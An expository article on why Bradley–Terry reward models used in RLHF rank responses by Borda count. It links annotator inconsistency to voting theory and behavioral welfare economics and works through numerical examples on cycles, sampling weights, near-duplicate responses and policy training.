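# Borda counting in reward models and the welfare criteria of behavioral economics

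## Inconsistent comparisons and two ways of reading them

A reward model gives each response of an AI system a single numerical score. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training language models toward qualities that people recognize but cannot write down as a formula. Annotators compare responses in pairs, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score well. The annotators' comparisons often contradict one another. Because the scores put all the responses in one order, fitting the model settles every contradiction, even if the developers never decided how. Researchers in two older fields have studied such conflicts. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, concerns how to combine the conflicting preferences of many people, and behavioral welfare economics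 concerns what is better for one person whose own choices conflict.

### From labels to win probabilities

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert 2026), a textbook revised in November 2026, describes the basic procedure. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect comparisons between answers, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on tasks with checkable solutions. It is used mostly to improve style and other qualities that are hard to measure. Nobody has a formula for scoring advice, but people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

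An annotator typically sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one, often on a scale that also records how much better it is. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this rating to a choice between the two responses before training, which discards the strength of the preference. The win probability p(a,b) is the share of comparisons between options a and b in which annotators chose a, so p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1. The win probabilities for all pairs form a table.

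*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity for a whole population, as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to the other on a given prompt. Real datasets contain only scattered entries from the full table of these probabilities. The possible responses to a prompt are practically unlimited, few annotators see any given pair, and the reward model extrapolates the rest from similar text. The complete table is a useful idealization because it separates the question of how to settle conflicts from the problem of thin data.

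Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that a win probability depends only on the difference between two scores:

p(a,b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a win probability of 0.5, a gap of about 0.4 gives 0.6, and a gap of about 2.2 gives 0.9. Under this assumption, odds multiply along a chain, so the entries of the table depend on one another. If annotators choose a over b at odds of 3 to 2 and b over c at odds of 9 to 1, they must choose a over c at odds of 27 to 2, or about 93% of the time.

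### Two tables that no scores can reproduce

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) constructs a table that breaks this constraint. In Example A, annotators choose a over b 60% of the time and b over c 90% of the time, but a over c only 60% of the time.

| Example A | against a | against b | against c | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
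| b | 0.4 | – | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.1 | – | 0.5 |

The Borda count of an option is the sum of its win probabilities against the other options. Dividing by the number of rivals gives the chance of beating one drawn at random and leaves the order unchanged. A Condorcet winner is an option that wins a majority of comparisons against every other option. Both ideas come from eighteenth-century France and both seem reasonable as definitions of "the best option", but they pick different options in Example A. Option a is the Condorcet winner, since it beats b and c by 60 to 40. Option b has the highest Borda count, because its large win over c more than makes up for its narrow loss to a. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring broad acceptability over dominance in any particular contest. Its critics complain that, for the same reason, it rewards bland options over distinctive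 ones.

Example B is a cycle. Annotators choose x over y 70% of the time, y over z 60% of the time, and z over x 55% of the time.

| Example B | against x | against y | against z | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 0.7 | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| y | 0.3 | – | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| z | 0.55 | 0.4 | – | 0.95 |

This table has no Condorcet winner, since every option loses to some other. The Borda count still ranks x first, then z, then y, although annotators prefer y to z in direct comparison. The Bradley–Terry model also fits this table badly. From the first two entries, it would predict that x beats z 78% of the time, but the actual figure is 45%. The majorities in Example B form a cycle, whereas in Example A they agree on an order (a, then b, then c) and the problem lies in the margins.

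### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but is not an input to the reward model. It includes the annotator's identity and instructions, lapses of judgment, and circumstances such as the date. They write u(a,z) for the utility of option a in context z. The win probability p(a,b) is then the share of contexts in which u(a,z) is greater than u(b,z), with ties counting as half. Choices within any one context are consistent, so inconsistency arises only from mixing contexts.

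Their construction of Example A illustrates this mixing. The context z is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Option a has utility 10 when z is at most 0.6 and utility 0 otherwise. Option b has utility 3 when z is at most 0.9 and utility 1 otherwise, and c always has utility 2. The ranking is therefore a, b, c in 60% of contexts; b, c, a in 30%; and c, b, a in 10%. Adding up these shares gives the table above.

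The arithmetic leaves open what a context is. Suppose that a is a long and thorough answer to a medical question, b a moderate one, and c a single line. The table could describe one reader who wants full detail on 60 days out of 100, has no patience for the long answer on 30, and is in a hurry on the other 10. It could equally describe a hundred readers with fixed tastes, sixty of whom always want the detail. Or the readers might have no relevant tastes, and the developers might have pooled sixty labels collected under an instruction to reward completeness with forty collected under other instructions. The table doesn't determine the mix of rankings either, because a population in which 50% rank the options a, b, c, 10% rank them a, c, b, and 40% rank them b, c, a would produce the same win probabilities.

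The cycle in Example B can also arise without any confused individuals. Suppose 30% of annotators rank the options x, y, z; 30% y, z, x; 25% z, x, y; and 15% x, z, y. Each annotator is consistent, but together they produce the cycle.

All of these sources occur in real data. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measures disagreement between people in MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time. On the 2,885 items where each pair was unanimous, experts and crowdworkers still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. This probably underestimates the disagreement between the groups, since unanimous items tend to be the easy ones. Averaged over items, however, the two groups ranked the six AI models in the dataset identically. A summary statistic can therefore look stable even when the individual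 labels that a reward model learns from often conflict.

There is less evidence on how often individuals change their answers, because few datasets ask anyone the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten annotators repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases, compared with about 50% expected from random choice. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better. The sample is small, but this difference is consistent with slight preferences being partly noise.

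Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found similar instability in PRISM, a dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. These are ratings of single responses, and a shift in a rating need not reverse a comparison. The two cases seem different in kind, because nobody has much reason to hold a preference about the greeting, whereas a neutral answer can strike the same person as balanced one day and evasive the next. Choosing A over B in 75% of contexts gives a win probability of 0.75 in either kind of case, but Ghafouri and colleagues would accept it as a weak preference in a case like the Kanye answer, and would discard or downweight the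 answers about the greeting.

Inconsistency is easiest to see when labels serve different purposes, because the developers create it themselves. HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, contains one set of comparisons in which annotators chose the more helpful response and another in which they chose the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted reward models to each kind of label and to both combined. Before fitting the models, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data under the opposite objective, since a model could otherwise infer the purpose of a label from the type of prompt. They then tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model fitted to helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, the model fitted to harmlessness labels for 3.7%, and the combined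 model for 25.1%. Pooling the labels produced this compromise between the two objectives without anyone having chosen it.

It would help to separate these sources if datasets recorded who made each label, under what instructions, and how the same person answered when asked again, but many don't. Jha tried four datasets and found two unusable for comparing annotators, because one had no items labeled by more than one person and the other was published only as aggregate scores. Even where such records exist, a standard reward model doesn't use them, since its only inputs are the prompt and the response.

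### What is better for a person, and what a group should choose

A behavioral welfare criterion is a rule for judging which options are better for a person whose choices no single ranking can explain. Ordinary welfare economics infers that x is better for someone than y if they pick x when y is available. This inference fails when choices reverse. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, give the example of a person who picks x over y at the moment the outcome arrives, but picks y over x when choosing a period earlier. A planner deciding on this person's behalf could follow either choice. Some would trust the earlier one because the person made it at a distance from temptation, while others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel argue that the pattern of choices is not enough to settle which view is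 right. Economists have therefore proposed several criteria, and Chambers and Hayashi (2012), in *Choice and individual welfare*, hold that any such method is subjective and depends on the economist who applies it.

A voting rule has a different purpose, which is to make a choice for a group whose members want different things. Halpern and colleagues argue that reward modeling becomes a problem of this kind as soon as annotators really disagree. Developers more often describe it as statistical estimation, in which every annotator reports the same underlying truth with some error. That description is reasonable when a question has a right answer, because more labels bring the estimate closer to it. It does not suit a population whose settled opinions split 60/30/10, because more labels only make the estimate of the split more precise.

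An economist and an election official can nevertheless use the same arithmetic. Each wants to turn a table of pairwise frequencies into a ranking, and the calculation is the same whether the frequencies are taken over people or over occasions. Suppose a hundred voters hold the rankings behind Example A, and each gives two points to their top option, one to the middle option and none to the last, as in a traditional Borda election. Option a receives 120 points, b receives 130 and c receives 50, which are the Borda counts in the table multiplied by a hundred. One reader whose rankings varied in the same proportions over a hundred days would produce the same totals. Some economists do treat a person as a small electorate. Bernheim and Rangel describe a proposal by Green and Hojman to explain apparently irrational choices as compromises among conflicting preferences that one person holds at once,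 and to judge that person's welfare by what those preferences agree on.

The justification for a voting rule does not carry over to one person's inconsistent choices. Voters have claims against one another, so it matters whether a rule is fair to a minority and whether people can gain by voting dishonestly, which they sometimes can under the Borda count. A person on one day has no such claim against the same person on another day. An economist may also have good grounds to ignore a choice that someone made while confused, but would need much stronger grounds to ignore a voter. Pooled labels mix individual wavering with disagreement between people in unknown proportions, so a developer cannot rely on only one of the two justifications.

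Under idealized conditions, the usual Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count. A reward model fitted to Example A would therefore score b above a, even though a wins every majority contest. Voting theorists have argued over the Borda count for two centuries. If the table instead records one person who wavers, which rule for judging that person's welfare does the reward model follow, and what would change under another rule?

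## Why a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks options by Borda count

When a developer fits a reward model to Example A, the Borda ranking follows from the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and not from any decision to count Borda points.

### The loss and three idealizations

For a single comparison, the Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choice. The loss is about 0.1 if the chosen response scores 2.2 higher than the rejected one, and about 2.3 if it scores 2.2 lower. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the sum of these losses over the dataset.

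The theorem about Borda counts assumes unlimited data, so that the share of comparisons in which annotators choose a over b equals p(a,b) exactly. It also assumes that developers sample every pair of options equally often, and that training can change each option's score without changing any other. Real reward models violate all three assumptions. They violate the third because a neural network computes the scores from the text, so similar responses tend to get similar scores.

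Under these idealizations, the loss for one prompt is

L(r) = −Σ [ p(a,b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)) + p(b,a) log σ(r(b) − r(a)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of options. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. The examples below therefore fix the lowest score at 0.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, rewrite this loss as a constant plus a weighted sum of the gaps between the actual and predicted win probabilities. Each gap is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero only when the two are identical. If some set of scores reproduces the table, training finds it. If none does, as in Examples A and B, training finds the closest table that scores can produce. This result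 does not show which option comes first in that closest table.

### From predicted wins to the Borda order

The answer comes from the slope of the loss. Consider what happens to the loss on the pair a and b when r(a) rises slightly. Differentiating gives

p(a,b) [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − 1] + [1 − p(a,b)] σ(r(a) − r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a,b).

The slope is simply the predicted win probability minus the actual one. Adding up over all of a's rivals gives the slope of the whole loss with respect to r(a). At the minimum this slope is zero for every option, so

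Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a,b), with both sums over the rivals b of a.

The right-hand side is a's Borda count. The left-hand side is the number of wins the model predicts for a if a meets each rival once. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, call this equality the "retrodictive criterion". They report an argument for it, going back to the mathematician Thomas Jech, that the results alone give no grounds for claiming that a team should have won more games than it did. They add that this argument overlooks the bias a finite number of games can introduce, but the idealized setting has no such bias.

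It remains to show that an option with more predicted wins also has a higher score. This is slightly awkward, because a and b face different opponents (a meets b, and b meets a). Halpern and colleagues remove the difficulty by letting each option also meet itself, which counts as a tie and adds 0.5 to every total. Now all options face the same field, and an option with score t has a predicted total of

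f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(c)), summed over all options c.

Every term rises strictly with t, so f does too. Since f(r(a)) equals a's Borda count plus 0.5, and likewise for b, option a has the higher score exactly when it has the higher Borda count. Options with equal Borda counts get equal scores.

The proof does not assume that the Bradley–Terry model is true of the annotators, so it applies even to contradictory data. It does depend on the logistic function. The older Thurstone–Mosteller model uses the normal distribution instead, and the slope of its loss weights some errors more than others. Predicted and actual wins then need not match, although Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits.

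### Options that never win

The argument assumes that some finite scores minimize the loss. This fails if annotators reject a garbled response every time they see it, because lowering its score always improves the predictions a little, so no finite score is low enough. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give the exact condition, which Lester Ford proved in 1957. Finite best scores exist if and only if, for every way of dividing the options into two groups, some option in each group sometimes beats an option in the other. Real data can easily violate this condition, since a response that appears in only one comparison and loses it has no wins.

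When there are two options and one always wins, the gap between their scores grows without limit. The usual remedy is regularization, a penalty on large scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues add (λ/2) Σ r(a)² to the loss, where λ is a positive number that the developer chooses. If λ is 0.1, the gap stops growing at about 2.1, and the model predicts that the better option wins 89% of the time. If λ is 0.01, the gap stops at about 3.9, and the prediction is 98%.

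With the penalty, the condition at the minimum becomes

Borda count of a = Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) + λ r(a).

The new term also rises with a's score, so the same proof works and the Borda order holds exactly for every positive λ. The penalty shrinks the gaps between scores, so the model now predicts too few wins for high-scoring options and too many for low-scoring ones. It also fixes the arbitrary constant, since the scores must now average zero.

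### Fitted scores for Example A

In Example A, the Borda counts are 1.2 for a, 1.3 for b and 0.5 for c. With c's score fixed at 0, the scores that match these counts are about 1.03 for a and 1.17 for b.

| Example A | Actual | Predicted | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 46.4% | +13.6 points |
| b over c | 90% | 76.4% | +13.6 points |
| c over a | 40% | 26.4% | +13.6 points |

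The model predicts the wrong win rate for every pair, but each option's predicted win rates add up to the correct total. For b, it predicts a 53.6% chance of beating a and a 76.4% chance of beating c, which add up to 1.3. It therefore predicts that b beats a more often than not, although annotators choose b over a only 40% of the time.

The model scores b above a because of the comparisons with c. Taken alone, b's 90% win rate against c implies a score 2.20 above c's, and a's 60% win rate implies a score 0.41 above c's. With those scores, b would beat a 86% of the time. But the direct comparisons between a and b imply that a should score 0.41 above b. The fit is a compromise, with b ahead by 0.15.

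Among scores that place a at or above b, the lowest average loss is 0.606 per comparison, reached when both score 1.10. The overall minimum is 0.605. The theorem establishes which option the idealized fit ranks higher, but a difference this small could easily disappear in a real training run.

The reversal can also go against an option that most people rank first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes five people choosing among colors. Three prefer blue to red and red to green, and two prefer red to green and green to blue. Most rank blue first, but red wins on Borda points with 7, against 6 for blue and 2 for green. A Bradley–Terry model fit to these rankings predicts that red beats blue about 58% of the time, but only 40% of the people prefer red to blue. The fitted scores are finite even though all five people prefer red to green,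 because some prefer green to blue and some prefer blue to red.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this result a defect because they think an alignment method should respect a majority. A defender of the Borda count could reply that nobody ranks red last, whereas two of the five rank blue last. The mathematics shows that anyone who fits the Bradley–Terry model under these conditions adopts the Borda ranking, but it doesn't settle whether they should.

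### What happens to the cycle

In Example B, with y fixed at 0, the fitted scores are about 0.34 for x and 0.07 for z.

| Example B | Actual | Predicted | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | 70% | 58.3% | +11.7 points |
| y over z | 60% | 48.3% | +11.7 points |
| z over x | 55% | 43.3% | +11.7 points |

The model's predictions preserve one of the three majorities, by a smaller margin, and reverse the other two. The three errors are again equal in size. With three options they must be, because each option's errors add up to zero. If x does better against y than the model predicts, x must do worse against z by the same amount, and the same holds for y and z. With more options the errors can form many overlapping cycles, but each option's errors still add up to zero. The fit therefore divides the table into a part that scores can express, which the reward model keeps, and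 a remainder that consists only of cycles, which it discards.

Neither the size of the cycle nor its direction affects the scores. Hamilton and colleagues show that reversing one result on each leg of a three-way cycle leaves every option's number of wins unchanged. Similarly, if we subtract 25 percentage points from each leg in Example B, annotators choose x over y 45% of the time, y over z 35% and z over x 30%. All three majorities flip, which reverses the cycle, but the Borda counts are still 1.15, 0.9 and 0.95, so the reward model is identical.

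If preferences form a perfectly even cycle, the fit discards the cycle and the idealized scores are all equal. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example in which three people each rank a different color first, and each color beats the next by two votes to one. All three colors have the same Borda count and so the same idealized score. In practice, they argue, randomness in training would give one color a slightly higher score, and the language model would then learn to favor it for no good reason.

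Combinatorial Hodge theory, a branch of mathematics, describes this kind of division in general. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, apply it to the log-odds of each comparison, log(p / (1 − p)), which the Bradley–Terry model equates with a difference in scores. The Hodge decomposition splits any complete table of log-odds uniquely into a table of score differences and a table of cycles. In Example B, the scores are 0.363 for x, 0.079 for z and 0 for y, and the cyclic part adds 0.484 to each leg of the cycle. For x over y, the two parts sum to 0.847, the log of the actual odds of 7 to 3.

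These scores are close to the fitted ones but not the same, because the fit matches total wins while the decomposition uses log-odds. Okahara and colleagues warn that a Bradley–Terry fit to win–loss data doesn't cleanly recover the score part. The two methods can even rank the options differently. In a version of Example A where a beats c 80% of the time, b beats c 99% of the time, and a still beats b 60% of the time, the Borda counts are 1.40 for a and 1.39 for b, so the reward model narrowly ranks a first. The score part of the log-odds puts b ahead by 0.80, because a 99% win rate means odds of 99 to 1 and an 80% win rate means only 4 to 1. To get the Borda order from a Hodge decomposition, one has to apply it to the win probabilities, where the step from 80% to 99% counts the same as the step from 50% to 69%.

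The discarded part can be large. Fang and colleagues point out that a table for n options has n(n − 1)/2 free entries, while the Bradley–Terry model describes it with n − 1 numbers. For ten options, that is 9 numbers for 45 entries, which leaves 36 for cycles. This is how much a table could contain that scores cannot express, but real preferences may contain little of it.

Okahara and colleagues model the cyclic part that Bradley–Terry discards. In their model, the log-odds for a pair are a difference in scores plus a cyclic term, and observed features of the pair can account for some of each. A prior pulls the cyclic terms toward zero unless the data support them, so the model behaves much like ordinary Bradley–Terry when the comparisons are consistent. The output includes the probability that the options can be ranked at all and a graph of the pairwise results that the data support with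 confidence. They tested the model on simulations and on two datasets of dominance contests between animals. It would not transfer directly to reward modeling, because it estimates terms for a fixed set of competitors, while a reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen. The usual training method also needs a single number for each response.

### From chess tournaments to hidden context

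The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the equality between predicted and actual wins in the late 1920s, in a paper about chess. The English version, Zermelo (2001), *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*, opens with tournaments in which every player meets every other equally often. Organizers already ranked players in these tournaments by games won. Zermelo wanted a method for tournaments with unequal schedules, where counting wins is unfair to players who faced stronger opponents. He gave each player a positive strength, assumed that players win in proportion to their strengths, and looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable. A modern reward score is the logarithm of such a strength.

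Zermelo also introduced a procedure for computing the strengths, which people still commonly use according to *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022), a paper that presents a faster alternative. When every pair meets once, each step replaces the strength s(a) by

(a's wins) / Σ [1 / (s(a) + s(b))], summed over the rivals b of a.

Example A shows how close this is to counting Borda points. If all three strengths start at 1, the first step gives 1.2, 1.3 and 0.5 for a, b and c, which are their Borda counts. The strengths of a and b relative to c are then 2.4 and 2.6. A second step moves these ratios to about 2.78 and 3.11, and they settle at 2.79 and 3.23, whose logarithms are the fitted scores of 1.03 and 1.17. The first step already puts the options in their final order, and the later steps only widen the gaps between them.

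Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* calls Zermelo's paper an isolated excursion and says that the field stayed mostly dormant for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model independently in 1952, while studying experiments that compare treatments in pairs. Rasch Measurement Transactions' *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes their advice to discuss differences between treatments using the logarithms of the strengths, because these lie on a linear scale. Reward models also use this logarithmic scale.

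Ford rediscovered the equality in 1957, when he also gave his condition for finite scores. In Zermelo's setting, the condition fails if, for example, a player lost every game, because no win links that player to the others. *An extension of Zermelo's model for ranking by paired comparisons* (Conner and Grant, 2000) notes that when the condition fails, the model may put the options in only a partial order, and analyzes an extension for such cases.

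According to Halpern and colleagues, all this work assumed that some set of strengths generated the results. This makes the Borda connection unsurprising, because a stronger player has a better chance against everyone and will rank higher under any sensible count. The connection matters more when the assumption fails, because different counts then disagree. Halpern and colleagues credit *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) with the statement closest to the modern theorem. By then, voting theorists and statisticians had been studying the same ordering under two names.

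Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the result to reinforcement learning from human feedback. They acknowledge a similar 2014 result by Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal, which did not consider hidden context. They added the interpretation of Borda count as the rule by which a reward model combines hidden contexts. The algebra hardly changes, but contradictions in the data, which Zermelo could treat as accidents of play, are now a lasting feature.

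### What policy training does with the scores

When developers train the language model (the policy) on these scores, they usually include a penalty for departing from the base model, the version that existed before this stage, because a policy that chases the score alone can drift into strange text. Halpern and colleagues write the goal as maximizing

(average reward) − (1/β) × (KL divergence of the policy from the base model).

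The number β sets how hard training pushes toward high rewards, and a small β keeps the policy close to the base model. If training reaches the exact optimum, the probability of a response y is

π(y) = π_base(y) · exp(β r(y)) / Z,

where π_base(y) is its probability under the base model and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio π(y) / π_base(y) therefore rises with the score. Since the scores are in Borda order, so are these ratios: the option with the highest Borda count gains the most relative to where it started.

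Suppose that the base model gives a, b and c from Example A with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

| Example A | Base model | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 54% | 28% |
| b | 30% | 38% | 72% |
| c | 20% | 8% | under 0.1% |

At β = 1, a and b both become more likely and c becomes less likely. The probability of b grows by a larger factor than that of a, about 1.26 against 1.09, but a remains the most common response because its initial probability was much higher. Option b overtakes a once β exceeds about 3.5. The final probabilities therefore need not be in Borda order, even though the factors by which they change are.

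Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this dependence on the base model as a problem in itself. The penalty softens the effect of a questionable reward by keeping the policy close to a model that hasn't been aligned with anyone's preferences. Weakening the penalty, which means raising β, turns small differences in score into large differences in behavior. In the table, a gap of 0.15 between the scores of a and b is enough to raise b from 30% of responses to 72%, even though annotators choose a over b in 60% of direct comparisons.

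## How sampling and model limits change the ranking

The Borda result assumes that comparisons are sampled evenly and that each response's score can be adjusted freely, but neither assumption holds for real reward models. When comparisons are sampled unevenly, the fitted ranking often still follows a Borda count, but one that gives some rivals more weight than others. When scores depend on shared features of the text, the model can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less, which no Borda count would do.

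### Uneven comparisons

Let w(a,b) be the share of all comparisons that pit a against b. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry loss weights its error on each pair by this share. The condition at the minimum therefore becomes

Σ w(a,b) [p(a,b) − σ(r(a) − r(b))] = 0, summed over the rivals b of a.

The model still matches each option's number of wins, but only over the comparisons that annotators completed, as in Zermelo's tournaments, where players had unequal schedules.

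Developers commonly draw both responses from the same source, for instance by sampling twice from one language model. If d(a) is the probability of drawing a, and the two draws are independent, a meets b with a frequency proportional to d(a)d(b). Halpern and colleagues show that the proof for the ideal case still works, and that the fit ranks options by

B(a) = Σ d(c) p(a,c), summed over all options c, with p(a,a) = 0.5.

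This weighted Borda count is the chance that option a beats a response drawn from the same source. Suppose the comparisons for Example A come from the base model described above, which produces a, b and c with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The weighted counts are then 0.55 for a, 0.53 for b and 0.33 for c, so a comes first. Option b's large win over c matters less when c is rare. In Example A, a ranks above b whenever c makes up less than a quarter of the sampled responses.

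The source of the comparisons can also change during training. With evenly sampled comparisons, b came first, and training at β = 1 produced a policy that gives response c only 8% of the time. If developers collected a second round of comparisons between responses sampled from that policy and fitted a new reward model to them, a would come first, even though no annotator had changed their mind.

Pair frequencies need not come from independent draws. For three options there is an exact rule that covers any frequencies. Write e(a,b) for the actual win probability of a over b minus the predicted one. Each option's weighted errors must add up to zero, so the weighted errors around the loop from a to b to c and back are all equal to one number k:

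w(a,b) e(a,b) = w(b,c) e(b,c) = w(c,a) e(c,a) = k.

The model therefore predicts that a beats c with probability p(a,c) + k/w(a,c), and that b beats c with probability p(b,c) − k/w(b,c). If a scores higher than b, a must have the higher predicted win rate against c, so

p(a,c) − p(b,c) + k [1/w(a,c) + 1/w(b,c)] > 0.

The model must also predict that a beats b more than half the time, which means that k is less than w(a,b)[p(a,b) − 1/2]. Replacing k with this larger number keeps the left-hand side positive:

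p(a,c) − p(b,c) + w(a,b) [1/w(a,c) + 1/w(b,c)] [p(a,b) − 1/2] > 0.

If a scores lower than b, every inequality reverses, and if they tie, the expression is zero, so a ranks above b exactly when the expression is positive. The first two terms compare how a and b do against c, and the last term measures how they do against each other. When all pairs are equally common, the multiplier on the last bracket is 2 and the rule reduces to the ordinary Borda count.

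In Example A, the first two terms add up to −0.3 and the last bracket is 0.1, so *a* needs a multiplier above 3. Comparing *a* with *b* twice as often as the other pairs gives a multiplier of 4.

| Comparisons of a with b, relative to each other pair | Score of a | Score of b | Predicted win rate of a over b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.03 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 1.5 times | 1.10 | 1.10 | 50% |
| 2 times | 1.14 | 1.06 | 52% |
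| 10 times | 1.27 | 0.94 | 58% |

The score of c is 0 throughout. As direct comparisons between a and b make up more of the data, the prediction approaches the actual figure of 60%.

With three options, any set of positive pair frequencies is equivalent to independent draws from some distribution, so the result is always a weighted Borda count. Doubling the comparisons between a and b, for example, has the same effect as drawing a, b and c with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. This stops being true with four options, because there are six pair frequencies and only four probabilities to adjust.

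The ranking can then violate even a unanimous preference. Suppose a third of annotators rank four responses in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, another third in the order 4, 1, 2, 3, and the rest in the order 3, 4, 1, 2. Everyone prefers response 1 to response 2. Two thirds also prefer 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 1. If developers collect only those last three comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model fits them perfectly by putting response 2 at the top and response 1 at the bottom, with scores 2.08 apart. Adding direct comparisons between 1 and 2 corrects the order only if they are more than a third as common as each of the others. A weighted Borda count could not rank 2 above 1, because anyone who prefers 2 to some rival also prefers 1 to that rival, so response 1 has at least as high a win rate against every opponent.

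Because annotators' time is expensive, some researchers propose comparing some pairs more often than others. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items with known true values and tested several ways of choosing pairs. Their best method borrows from Swiss chess tournaments and favors pairs whose outcome is hard to predict. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and a Bradley–Terry fit to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. Since every item had a true value, the choice of pairs affected only how quickly each method found the right order, but when preferences are contradictory, it can also affect which order the method finds. In Example A, a and b have similar scores, so this kind of method would compare them with each other more often than with c, and a Bradley–Terry fit to the results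 would tend to favor a.

Developers can also remove contradictions by how they build the data. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly if the winning and losing responses for a prompt come from two independent sources, such as a "good" generator and a "bad" one. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between how often the good source produces it and how often the bad one does. A response that makes up 30% of the good source's output and 10% of the bad source's gets a score of log 3, or about 1.10, regardless of how annotators would have judged it.

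### Near-duplicate responses

A language model often gives the same answer in many slightly different wordings. Suppose that Example A also includes exact copies of b or c, that a response and its copy each win half of their comparisons against each other, and that annotators again compare all pairs equally often.

| Responses | Borda count of a | Borda count of b | Borda count of c | Ranked first |
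|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | b |
| One extra copy of b | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 | a and b tie |
| Two extra copies of b | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 | a |
| One extra copy of c | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.0 | b |

Each copy of b adds 0.6 to the count of a, because a usually beats b, but only 0.5 to the count of b itself. A copy of c adds 0.6 to a and 0.9 to b. Adding copies of a response therefore has the same effect as raising its sampling probability. One extra copy of b reduces c's share of the responses from a third to a quarter, the share at which a and b tie.

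Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding copies of an option cannot change the winner. The Borda count lacks this property. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) adapts the idea to reward models, where exact copies are easy to delete but close paraphrases are not. It calls a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a response sufficiently similar to an existing one changes the existing scores as little as desired, and the new response gets nearly the same score as the one it resembles. The paper assumes that annotators value similar responses similarly. The standard Bradley–Terry fit with a penalty on large scores is not robust in this sense.

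Their remedy weights each response by how unusual it is. The method represents responses as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the share of this space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. In one of their examples, the space is a unit square, and the three responses at (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response at (0.9, 1) gives it a weight of 0.395 and reduces the weight of the one at (1,1) to 0.025. The other two fall only to 0.34 and 0.24, so most of the new response's weight comes from the similar response at (1,1).

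The revised loss multiplies each pair's term by the weights of both responses. This has the same form as independent sampling, so the result is again a weighted Borda count, but the weights depend on the geometry instead of on how often the language model produced each response. If a, b and c in Example A each represented a third of the space, copies of b would share b's third, and b would stay first. Procaccia and colleagues also interpret their method as approximating the fit that developers would get if the dataset contained every possible response.

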